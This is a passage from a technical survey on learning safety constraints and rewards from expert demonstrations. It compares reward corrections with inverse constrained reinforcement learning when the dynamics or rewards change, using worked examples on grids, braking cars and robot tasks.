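Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when the penalty moves to another environment. In their example, one route to a goal passes through an unsafe state and earns a reward of 2, while a safe route earns 1. The expert takes the safe route. A learner can explain this with a correction of $-1-\beta$ on the unsafe state, for any positive $\beta$. In the target environment, a wind and a change in the rewards make the unsafe route worth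 $2+\beta$ and the safe one $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the totals are:

| | Unsafe route | Safe route | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, reward only | 2 | 1 | Unsafe route |
| Source, with correction of −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe route |
| Target, reward only | 2.5 | 0.5 | Unsafe route |
| Target, with correction of −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Unsafe route |

A hard constraint on the unsafe state gives the right answer in both environments, because it excludes the unsafe route whatever that route earns.

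The failure depends on the size of the penalty. Any penalty above 1 fits the source demonstrations, and any penalty above 2 would have kept the agent safe in this target. But the training objective stops improving once the expert's behaviour is optimal, so a penalty of 10 scores no better than one of 1.5. The demonstrations show only how large the penalty must be to explain the detour, and the target may need a larger one.

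Yue and colleagues also give a numerical version on a grid of two columns and five rows. The goal is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and the learned correction on the unsafe cell is −3. From the cell just below the unsafe one, going straight up is worth 1.9 and going around is worth 2.401, so the agent goes around. In the target environment, the goal is worth 20 and moves are noisy in four cells. Going straight up is now worth 6.8 and going around is worth 4.046, so the agent enters the unsafe cell.

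The same arithmetic shows that the change in reward causes this failure, not the change in dynamics. If the goal's value doubles and no noise is added, going up is worth 6.8 and going round 4.802, so the agent already chooses the unsafe cell. If the noise is added and the goal stays at 10, going round is worth roughly 2.0, still slightly more than the 1.9 for going up. The margin is so small that more noise could reverse this.

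### What the safety guarantee covers

The general result behind the example is Theorem 5.3. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total, including the correction, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert. Let $Q'$ be the equivalent value in the target, where the agent follows the target's expert. Yue and colleagues show that

$$Q' - Q = (Y')^{-1}\left[(r' - r) + (Y - Y')\,Q\right],$$

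where $r$ and $r'$ are the two rewards, and $Y = I - \gamma P \pi_E$ combines the source dynamics $P$ with the expert's policy $\pi_E$. $Y'$ is the same expression for the target. The shift has one part that comes from the new reward and another that comes from the new dynamics and the new expert policy. The correction fails when this shift favours an unsafe action by more than the margin that the expert's action had in the source. In the grid example, the margin was 0.501, while the unsafe move gained 4.9 and the safe one only about 1.6.

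For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove a more favourable result, Lemma 5.2. If an action would earn more reward than the expert's choice but an optimal expert never takes it, the action must violate the constraint. Let $G$ be the set of state-action pairs for which this is true in both the source and the target. By the lemma, a cost function learned by ICRL prevents the agent from taking any action in $G$, because no reward in the target can compensate for a violation.

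The guarantee covers only $G$, and the theory requires only that $G$ is not empty, so a single shared violation would satisfy the assumption and leave every other danger in the target uncovered. Whether a state-action pair belongs to $G$ also depends on the dynamics. In the braking example, holding 20 m/s for another moment at 40 m from the wall violates nothing on a dry road, but on ice the crash is already certain. That pair is therefore outside $G$, where the lemma doesn't apply, and the car is safe only if it plans far enough ahead.

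The proof also assumes that an unsafe action itself has a positive cost, but a learned cost only has to make the action *lead to* more cost than the expert's choice. This cost can belong to the next state, as it does for the unsafe cell in the grid. This gap in the proof matters when the dynamics change. If a crosswind makes the same action lead to a different unsafe state, one the source demonstrations gave no reason to assign a cost to, the action is still in $G$ but the learned cost does not prevent it.

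A valid constraint must also avoid giving up too much reward for safety. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint forbidding everything the expert did not do would satisfy the lemma. They bound the lost reward in a separate theorem, which depends on how similar the two sets of dynamics are. Qadri and colleagues' result implies that such losses are likely when the expert was less agile than the target robot.

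### Soft constraints can fail in the same way as penalties

Soft constraints do not have this guarantee, because the expected cost they limit depends on the dynamics. Yue and colleagues show that this cost can shift when the dynamics or the expert's policy changes, but not when only the reward changes. This robustness to reward changes is one advantage that a soft constraint keeps over a reward correction.

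They tested this advantage on a 7 × 7 grid by changing only the reward for reaching the goal, which was 1 in the source environment. The reward correction remained safe when the target reward was 1.2 or 1.4 but was unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The learned constraint was safe at every value.

They also describe a case in which the constraint fails when only the dynamics change. Entering an unsafe cell has a true cost of 1, and the budget is 0.8 (ignoring the discount, which is the same throughout). In the source, a direct path enters the cell with certainty, so the expert avoids it. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this because it is also above the budget. In the target, the agent slips sideways 10% of the time, so the path enters the cell with probability 0.9. The expected learned cost is then 0.765, which is within the budget, but the expected true cost is 0.9, which exceeds it. The agent therefore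 takes the path and violates the true constraint.

The reward correction had the same weakness. In both cases, the learned number was just large enough to explain the source demonstrations, and a small change made it too small. For a soft constraint, the learner therefore has to know which states are costly and also get the size of the cost right relative to the budget.

### The price in samples

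Learning an explicit constraint may take more data. Yue and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action, and receives a sample of the next state and of the expert's action. To reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples is at most, up to logarithmic terms,

$$\frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for a reward correction,} \qquad \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^6 \varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for a constraint,}$$

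where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The bound for a constraint is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, apart from the constants. At the discount factor of 0.7 that they use in their grids, this factor is about 11. At 0.99, a common choice for robots, it is 10,000.

ICRL uses the extra samples to estimate which actions would earn more than the expert's, because the constraint has to forbid those actions. This is hardest when an unsafe action earns only slightly more than the safe one, and the constant $\sigma$ grows as that difference shrinks. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that ICRL always needs more data. In the experiments, the reward correction did converge faster in the source environments.

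### Experiments that change the reward and the dynamics together

The main experiments use four 7 × 7 grids in which an agent must reach a goal without entering forbidden cells. In the source grids, the agent makes a random move 5% of the time, and the goal is worth 1. In the targets, it makes a random move 10% of the time, and the goal is worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, respectively. Yue and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds. In the targets, the cost fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's with the learned constraints, while the cost stayed above zero with the reward corrections.

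This may be because the corrections were too small. According to the colour scales on the researchers' maps, they were no larger than about half a unit, which suits a goal worth 1 but is unlikely to deter an agent from taking a shortcut to a goal worth 15. The soft-constraint test on the first grid also showed that a reward of 1.6 can be enough to make a correction unsafe, even when the dynamics stay the same. The effect of the extra random moves therefore can't be separated from that of the larger reward.

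Yue and colleagues also tested half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must not go more than three units backwards. The target multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations, but did not change how the robot moved. The correction again failed to prevent violations, and the constraint transferred better. This supports using constraints when rewards or sensors change, but provides little evidence about new dynamics.

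| Test | Change in reward | Change in dynamics | Explicit constraint | Reward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged Ant (Anwar and colleagues) | None | Two legs disabled | Expert-level reward | Not tested as a penalty |
| Four grids (Yue and colleagues) | Goal worth 2 to 15 times as much | Twice as many random moves | Cost falls to zero | Cost stays above zero |
| First grid, soft constraint | Goal worth up to twice as much | None | Safe throughout | Unsafe from 1.6 times |
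| Worked case, soft constraint | None | Agent slips 10% of the time | Violates the true constraint | Not tested |
| Half-cheetah | 1.1 times as much | None (noisier observations) | Transfers better | Violations |

None of these tests compares a constraint with a reward correction while changing only the dynamics. The two tests that change only the dynamics have opposite results for the constraint. However, one was an experiment with a near-hard constraint, and the other was a constructed case with a soft one.

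### Learning a penalty and using it as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues had already proposed a way to avoid the problem. A designer can learn the penalty by IRL, then treat it as the cost function of a constrained problem in the target environment and search for a new multiplier there. They argue that this loses nothing in transfer, because the learned penalty differs from an ICRL cost function only in scale.

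This works in the example with two routes. The correction of −1.5 becomes a cost of 1.5 on the unsafe state, and the solver raises the multiplier $\lambda$ until the agent obeys the constraint. In the target, the unsafe route is worth $2.5 - 1.5\lambda$, which falls below the safe route's 0.5 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.33. Yue and colleagues tested the correction only as a fixed penalty, so their experiments are evidence against carrying over a fixed penalty. They do not show that IRL is a bad way to learn a constraint.

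For the conversion to work, the learned function should penalise what the expert avoided, not reward what the expert did. In the example, a bonus of 1.5 on the safe route would explain the demonstrations as well as a penalty on the unsafe state, but it would not mark anything as forbidden. Yue and colleagues allow corrections of either sign, and the learned corrections in two of their four grids appear to include both. Hugessen and colleagues push the cost towards positive values, and towards zero on the states that the expert visited. The conversion can still go wrong, as with the GAIL baseline on the Ant robot, which worked well as a penalty in the source but was over-conservative as a constraint on other robots.

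*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* is the closest test of this idea. The method first learns a complete reward by IRL. It then explains as much of this reward as it can with features that the designer has linked to the task, and treats the remainder as a constraint. In a new environment, the solver searches for a new multiplier, and the agent may enter any state whose learned cost is no higher than the highest in the demonstrations.

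One task was to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The researchers then tested it with three types of object, whose shapes affect how they respond to the tray's movement. Half of the 6,000 test runs kept start and goal positions similar to those in the demonstrations. Across the tray task and two others, the success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best IRL or ICRL method's. This is encouraging evidence for learning with IRL and transferring a constraint, although the 72% figure covers changes in position and layout as well as dynamics.

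### Rewards learned without a known task

A reward correction starts from a known reward, but many applications of IRL have to learn the whole reward from behaviour. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that optimising such a reward can be unsafe even in the source environment. They also prove that a single penalty cannot always explain an expert's behaviour on two tasks, even if both rewards are known.

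Suppose a soft constraint allows a driver to use a risky shortcut on 30% of trips. The shortcut saves 1 unit of reward on one task and 3 on another, so the best policy in both is to use it on exactly 30% of trips. If a learned reward replaces the limit with a penalty, a driver who maximises that reward will mix the two routes only if they are equally good. The penalty must therefore be exactly 1 on the first task and 3 on the second. Even with the right penalty, using the shortcut on every trip would earn the same learned reward and break the limit. A constrained solver avoids both problems because it keeps the limit and finds a new multiplier for each task.

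These proofs rely on soft constraints. If the constraint is hard and some policy can obey it, a large enough penalty will work for both tasks, but the demonstrations again do not show how large it has to be.

Lindner and colleagues propose recording the average amount of each feature, such as time spent close to other cars, that a safe demonstration accumulates. They permit any policy whose averages lie between those of the demonstrations. If the true costs are weighted sums of these features, every such policy is safe. This also holds under new dynamics if the features, weights and limits stay the same, but the new environment may have no policy with such averages. In their experiments, the learned constraints transferred safely to other tasks and environments, whereas methods based on IRL often learned unsafe policies.

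Constraints do not always do better than rewards, however. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) compared three constraint learners and two IRL methods on four tasks with rules about the order of events, such as avoiding blue areas until reaching a green one. The test environments had new layouts, uneven surfaces or steeply tilted holes. All five methods broke the rules in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for one IRL method on one task, where the robot often got stuck at the start. The constraint learners could not represent rules about order because they assigned a cost to each state and action separately. A method designed for such rules did better on every task but still broke them in 63.3% of episodes when inserting a peg into a tilted hole, though most of these violations were slight.

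The case for learned rewards is strongest when the expert has worked under several different dynamics. For that case, Villin and colleagues give a guarantee on transfer that holds for any target dynamics. Yue and colleagues' results for constraints assume one expert in one environment, so they give no equally broad guarantee.

### What speaks for each choice

An explicit constraint is better when the rule is absolute and the target's rewards will differ from the source's. Scobee and Sastry (2019) made this argument, noting that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more natural as a hard constraint than as a penalty. This choice also requires that the designer can train or plan in the target environment, because the solver has to find a new multiplier there.

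A reward correction is attractive when data is scarce and the agent will stay in the source environment. It can also be a first step towards a constraint if it is never positive and is close to zero wherever the expert went. Anyone who has to carry it over as a fixed penalty should compare that penalty with the largest reward the agent could gain by breaking the rule in the target environment.

A penalty can also describe more accurately what the expert wanted. A driver who always avoids a toll road may think the time saved isn't worth the toll. If a landslide then adds three hours to the free route, this driver would pay the toll, but an agent with a hard constraint would not. If the free route is closed, the constrained problem has no solution, whereas a penalty still lets the agent choose the least bad option. The designer can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether the driver regarded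 the toll road as expensive or forbidden, so they have to find out another way, such as by asking.

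## Collect demonstrations under several dynamics

Watching experts pursue the same aims under different dynamics can resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations, as can asking the expert. For learned rewards, two sufficiently different environments can be enough in theory. Extra environments help less with hard constraints, because an expert who never enters a forbidden state doesn't show why it is forbidden.

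### Why one environment leaves the answer open

A change known as potential shaping produces a whole family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour in a single environment. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential. At every step, add the discounted potential of the next state and subtract the potential of the current one. On average, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

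$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\Phi(s')\right] - \Phi(s).$$

These additions cancel along a trajectory. Whatever the agent receives on its way into a state, it pays back with the same discount on the next step. Over an unlimited horizon, only the potential of the starting state remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

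Every policy gains or loses this same amount, so the best policy doesn't change, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which of the two rewards the expert was maximising. But the terms cancel only if the average over next states uses the right dynamics $P$. A learned reward is a fixed number for each state and action, so it still reflects the source's transition probabilities when it is used under different dynamics.

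Suppose an action leads from state A to state B, which the agent can never leave. B has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Shaping adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the reward for the action. In B, it then adds $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ at every step, and these penalties sum to −9 when discounted back to A, which cancels the initial 9.

In the target environment, the same action reaches B only half the time and otherwise ends in a third state, which the agent can't leave either. The agent still collects the 9, but on average it later loses only 4.5. The action looks 4.5 better than it is, so the agent will prefer it to an alternative that is worth up to 4.5 more.

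With the signs reversed, the same numbers describe a learned penalty. Let B be a crash with a true penalty of 1 per step, which totals 9 from A. A learner can explain the expert equally well by assigning a penalty of 9 to the action that leads to the crash and none afterwards. If that action leads to a crash only half the time in the target, its true expected penalty falls to 4.5, but the learned penalty stays at 9. The learner has penalized the point where failure became certain under the source dynamics instead of the failure itself, much as a learned hard constraint extends from the failure set to the inevitable-failure set.

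### How different the environments must be

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) work out how much a second environment helps. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and so takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. These frequencies show how much better each action is, which determines the reward up to potential shaping. On a grid with 25 cells and four actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers, and potential shaping can still change them in 25 independent ways.

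A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics narrows this down. Suppose A also has an action that always leads to the third state. To match how often the experts choose each action, the shaped reward in the example needs a bonus of 9 in the source environment and 4.5 in the other. No single bonus works in both environments, so a learner that sees both experts can reject this shaped reward.

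Earlier researchers showed that experts' policies in two environments determine the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only reward shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in both. A constant affects all policies equally, so a reward recovered this precisely transfers to any dynamics. However, the proof requires knowing the experts' policies exactly, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the result can be badly misleading when only recordings of the experts are available.

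In their example, an agent earns 1 for every step it spends in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In one source environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by $\beta$. The condition on the two environments holds for every $\beta$ above zero. But when $\beta$ is small, the agent has almost no influence in either environment, so its behaviour gives almost no information about the reward, and the opposite of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, a policy trained on this opposite reward loses about 4.8 out of a total reward of at most 10.

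Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The shaping terms that are harmless under given dynamics form a flat space, like a plane through the origin but with one dimension for each state. Principal angles describe how two such spaces are tilted relative to each other, extending the idea of the angle between two planes to more dimensions. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second, $\theta_2$, is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on up to the largest angle, $\theta_{\max}$.

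The angle $\theta_1$ is always zero, because adding a constant is harmless under any dynamics. The next angle, $\theta_2$, measures how close the two environments are to sharing another ambiguity. If the dynamics are nearly the same, all the angles are small.

For two experts, the loss in any target environment is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

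where $\hat{\varepsilon}$ limits how far each expert is from optimal under the learned reward, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem and the entropy bonus. An angle of 6° instead of 60° makes the bound about 91 times larger. In the example with the opposite reward, $\theta_2$ shrinks with $\beta$, so the bound becomes useless just when the demonstrations do.

For one expert, the bound depends on the target dynamics $P'$:

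$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta} \max\left\{\frac{2\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}(P, P')\right\}.$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. More demonstrations can reduce $\hat{\varepsilon}$, but they don't change the $\theta_{\max}$ term. A reward learned from one expert therefore has a useful guarantee only for similar dynamics. Learning from two experts in sufficiently different environments can give a reward that transfers anywhere.

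The large constants in the bound are a serious limitation. With the usual entropy bonus, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for two experts contains a factor of $4^{12}$, about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst case, and in their experiment the angle predicted how well the reward transferred. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. When the wind was stronger, the two environments differed more, and the learned reward worked better in a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged controls.

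### The corresponding bound for a constraint

Yue and colleagues, whose safety results for hard constraints concern only whether the agent avoids violations, adapt the one-expert bound to ask how well a learned cost function preserves good behaviour. Their Theorem 5.7 gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta} \max\left\{\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma},\; \frac{d_1^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}(P, P')}{2}\right\}.$$

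| | Learned reward | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fit under the source dynamics | $\hat{\varepsilon}$: how far the expert is from optimal under the learned reward | $\varepsilon_1$: the same for the learned cost, but with the target's reward and multiplier |
| Change in dynamics | $\theta_{\max}$ between source and target | $\theta_{\max}$ between source and target |
| Uncertainty about the function | $D$: largest distance between two candidate rewards | $d_1$: distance between the learned and the true cost, ignoring the target's potential shaping |
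| What $\varepsilon$ limits | Loss under the true reward when the agent follows the learned one | Loss under the learned cost when the agent follows the true one |

Although the two bounds are similar, the one for constraints is harder to use. A designer can choose $D$ in advance by limiting the size of the rewards, whereas $d_1$ depends on the unknown true cost. The demonstrations also determine $\varepsilon_1$ only if the reward and the multiplier stay the same in the target. Because $\varepsilon$ combines reward and penalty in one number, a small value does not rule out constraint violations.

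The proof also mistakenly replaces costs with others that are equivalent under the target dynamics but not under the source dynamics, where $\varepsilon_1$ applies. Once the target's potential shaping is set aside, $d_1$ is already the error that matters in the target, up to the multiplier, but the theorem multiplies it by a sine that is usually below 1. If the cost fits perfectly under the source dynamics and the multiplier is 1, the error would then have to be smaller than itself. Using the ordinary distance between the two costs, times the target's multiplier, repairs the argument and gives a bound of the same form as the one for rewards.

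Yue and colleagues leave learning from several experts to future work, so they offer no counterpart to the two-expert theorem. That theorem is hard to extend to soft constraints because it assumes that both experts maximise the same reward. Two experts who keep to the same cost budget under different dynamics will generally need different multipliers $\lambda$, so the penalised rewards $r - \lambda c$ that describe their behaviour will differ too.

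### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

A learner that combines demonstrations from several environments has to explain each expert's behaviour with the right dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics can badly distort the recovered reward. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. They show that no error in the dynamics is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, and two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are nearly unrelated.

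The proof relies on rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state. For such rewards, potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal under any dynamics, because each added term is calculated from the state the agent actually reached. Other reward changes have no effect only under particular dynamics. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching B and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching C leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. But if the true probability of reaching B is 0.51, the same change raises the expected reward by 20.

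Skalse and Abate obtain the same result for a slightly wrong discount factor. They also show that small errors in the observed policy can have equally large effects, because very different rewards can produce almost the same policy. This matters for anyone who estimates the expert's policy from a limited number of recordings. Misjudging how randomly the expert acts, however, is harmless as long as the rest of the model is right.

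These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and the example needs additions of 1,000 to turn a 1% error into a difference of 20. Skalse and Abate's scale also adjusts every reward to a common size, so a difference counts fully even if little reward is at stake. Their result is therefore compatible with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound, which limits the size of the rewards and guarantees a small loss for a small change in dynamics. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of candidate rewards, but that set must then include the true reward.

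*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) analyzes how errors in the estimated dynamics affect the constraints the learner recovers. We should expect such errors because the method estimates the local dynamics from the safe demonstrations.

### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

Changing an environment is often cheaper than recording an expert in it. A laboratory can swap the weight in a robot's gripper in a minute, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose each new environment according to what it has learned so far:

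1. Keep a set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, weighted by how plausible they are.
2. In each candidate environment, find the single policy that does best on average over these rewards.
3. Calculate how much this policy loses, on average, compared with policies that know the true reward.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest.

The procedure avoids environments where nothing can be achieved, because all policies perform about equally there. It also ignores uncertainty about states that no good policy would visit.

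The researchers tested the idea in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so extra demonstrations never reveal the other two. By moving the walls, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Demonstrations in three randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some of the mazes had no route to any goal.

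In larger tests, they changed gravity and the bodies of simulated robots, or added walls to a continuous maze. Each learner received 50 demonstrations, either all from one environment or spread over several. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned rewards in ten environments that the expert had never visited. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

| Test | Environments chosen by the learner | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
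|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Demonstrations from several environments gave better results than demonstrations from one in almost every case, but choosing the environments carefully helped clearly only in the maze and with the swimmer. For the other two robots, random choice did at least as well, and the differences were within the margin of error. Most of the improvement for those robots came from the variety of environments. A learned reward does not always transfer best, since policies that simply imitated the expert scored 110 and 130 on the swimmer, although they did poorly elsewhere.

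Kleine Buening and colleagues give no guarantee on how many demonstrations their method needs, but Villin and colleagues give one for a method that directly measures how informative demonstrations are. Demonstrations in an environment are informative about a part of the reward if a small change to that part would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. In a warm-up phase, the learner cycles through all available dynamics until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. In the active phase, it uses this estimate to pick the dynamics that would reveal the most about the parts it knows least.

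The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It also assumes a finite set of known dynamics and an expert who acts with a known degree of randomness. After the warm-up, the worst loss over the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of demonstrations. The number of available dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up.

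The loss bound for a target outside this set has a second term, which covers parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. Recording more demonstrations under those dynamics does not reduce this term. For example, recordings of drivers on a hundred kinds of dry road may reveal nothing about what matters on ice.

Villin and colleagues report that their approach needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. With 100 random mazes to choose from, their learner did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did after 100. But this learner skipped the warm-up that the guarantee requires. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

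They also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen dynamics, after 100 demonstrations in small random environments. When the ten source dynamics were all about equally different from each other, the worst loss was 0.18 for IRL in one environment, 0.032 for cycling through all ten and 0.029 for the two-phase method. Nearly all of the improvement came from using ten environments instead of one. How the environments were chosen mattered more when some of the source dynamics were close to each other and others were isolated, where the losses were 0.24, 0.20 and 0.14.

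Surprisingly, the learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The assumed expert moves at random in these mazes, which shows that all the reachable cells are equally good. A person might instead give up or head for the goal anyway, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion. These mazes are best left out when a human gives the demonstrations.

Actively choosing demonstrations can also help when learning constraints. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that this recovered constraints more accurately than random sampling did, for simulated vehicles and a robot arm. But each constraint was learned from demonstrations on a single system, so the results are about choosing where the expert starts and goes, not which dynamics to use.

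### Intersecting the constraints learned under each dynamics

For hard constraints, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a separate constraint from each set, and taking the minimum of the learned costs in every state. A state then stays forbidden only if all the constraints forbid it. They expect the intersection of the forbidden sets to approximate the failure set, but they have not tested the method.

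The braking example shows the limits of this approach. At 20 m/s, the rule learned on a dry road forbids being closer than 25 m to the wall, while the rules learned on a wet road and on ice forbid being closer than 50 m and 100 m. The three rules overlap only below 25 m, so their intersection is the dry-road rule, which comes from the most capable of the three systems, rather than the wall itself. The demonstrations on the wet road and on ice add nothing. Reducing the forbidden distance to 1 m would require a demonstration from a car that brakes at 200 m/s², about 25 times as hard as the car on the dry road.

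A better way of combining the data would not help. Suppose some drivers only want to avoid the wall, while others also follow the dry-road rule on every surface. Like the planner in the braking example, the second group still has to start braking 100 m away on ice and 50 m away on the wet road. The two groups therefore drive identically on all three surfaces, and no learner can tell them apart.

The theorem for two experts does not contradict this, because it requires an expert who takes every action with some probability, so that how bad each action is can be inferred from how often the expert takes it. An expert under a hard constraint never takes a forbidden action, so its frequency is zero whether it leads to a crash in half a second or breaks a rule that only matters elsewhere.

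The intersection is still useful because it always contains the failure set, and it is correct for any target that is no more capable than at least one of the source systems, provided that a planner looks ahead until the vehicle has stopped. It can also be smaller than each of the original sets. If one car has strong brakes and another has sharp steering, the intersection forbids only states from which neither car could avoid failure. Recording vehicles with different strengths is therefore more useful than recording progressively weaker versions of the same vehicle.

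Imperfect learners often produce constraints that forbid safe states the expert never happened to visit. Intersecting the constraints removes such a prohibition if any one of them permits the state, but it removes correct prohibitions in the same way. If each of five constraints wrongly permits an independent, random 5% of the failure set, the intersection permits about 23% of it.

The recordings from the slower surfaces do give a hint about the wall. Each of the three distances equals $200/b$, where $b$ is the braking strength, and this formula gives zero for a car with unlimited brakes. Extending the pattern that far assumes that drivers would come closer to the wall if they could, which we can't confirm from the recordings. A car that brakes at 16 m/s² could settle whether they would, since it needs only 12.5 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its driver is still doing 20 m/s at 15 m from the wall,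 the 25 m limit came from the other car's brakes.

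## Choose the features the constraint may depend on

A learner watching careful drivers near a wall could describe what they avoid by distance, speed, the brake light or the name of the street. Several of these descriptions may fit the demonstrations equally well, but they will not all hold on another road. The designer can rule some of them out in advance by choosing which features the constraint may use.

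### What makes a state a violation

A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables with one rule for each. The rule calculates the variable $Y_i$ from its direct causes and some random noise $E_i$:

$$Y_i = f_i(\text{causes of } Y_i,\; E_i)$$

The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An intervention sets one variable directly, which removes the arrows into it and leaves the other rules unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces this kind of modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s.

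A model of the car and the wall needs four rules:

- Braking and the grip of the road determine how the speed changes.
- Speed determines how the distance to the wall changes.
- Distance determines whether there is a violation, which happens when the car touches the wall.
- Braking switches on the brake light.

A new road surface changes only how braking affects speed. Distance still determines violations in the same way, so a constraint that depends on distance alone remains correct. The dry-road rule from the braking example, which forbids being closer than $v^2/16$ metres, fails when the grip changes because it combines the definition of a violation with the effect of braking. The brake light tends to be on when a careful driver approaches a wall, but it plays no part in the violation.

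Distance is therefore a causally grounded feature, meaning that it is part of what makes a state a violation. A constraint that relies on the brake light would be spurious, because it fits the demonstrations through a correlation that can break elsewhere. The features that a learner might pick up differ in what would break them:

| Feature | Example | What would break the constraint | Causally grounded? |
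|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with an obstacle, or distance to it | Touching a wall | A different obstacle or a different kind of harm | Yes |
| Limit of the agent's body | A gearbox that fails above a certain torque | A different gearbox | Yes, for that body |
| Legal or social rule | A speed limit | A different country or a change in the law | Yes, where the rule applies |
| Safety margin | Staying 25 m from a wall at 20 m/s | Different brakes or grip | No |
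| Demonstrator's habit | Always taking the same street | A different demonstrator | No |
| Closeness to the goal | Staying within 6 m of the destination | A different goal | No |

A speed limit is causally grounded because the law defines the violation by speed. It applies on ice as well as on tarmac, though not in every country. A vehicle's physical limits are less clear-cut. Exceeding a gearbox's limits would break it, but the acceleration limit in Scobee and Sastry's example only describes what one engine can do.

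Safety margins are the hardest to recognise as dependent on the dynamics, because they look like sensible rules. Qadri and colleagues showed that even an ideal learner builds the expert's dynamics into them.

### When the task's reward leaks into the constraint

ICRL usually takes the expert's reward as given, so if the designer gets it slightly wrong, the constraint has to account for the difference. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for arriving and loses 0.1 per step for every metre it is from its destination, but the designer knows only about the reward for arriving. A learner can explain why the robot hurries with a cost of 0.1 per metre at each step. If all the demonstrations began within 6 m of the destination, the highest cost per step in them is 0.6. A robot that starts 10 m away in a new building would begin in a state with a cost of 1, which would look forbidden.

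In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park try to keep such leftovers out of the constraint by splitting the learned reward into a task part and a remainder:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{rest}}, \qquad c = -r_{\text{rest}}$$

The method picks the task reward, among those the designer's chosen features allow, that on its own would produce behaviour closest to that of the full reward. In the delivery example, if those features include the distance to the destination, the task reward can account for the 0.1 per metre, so the remainder doesn't penalise distance.

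The researchers tested this on the tray-carrying task and two others:

- In tray-carrying, the constraint was the 15-degree limit on tilting, and the task features were the positions of the tray and the goal.
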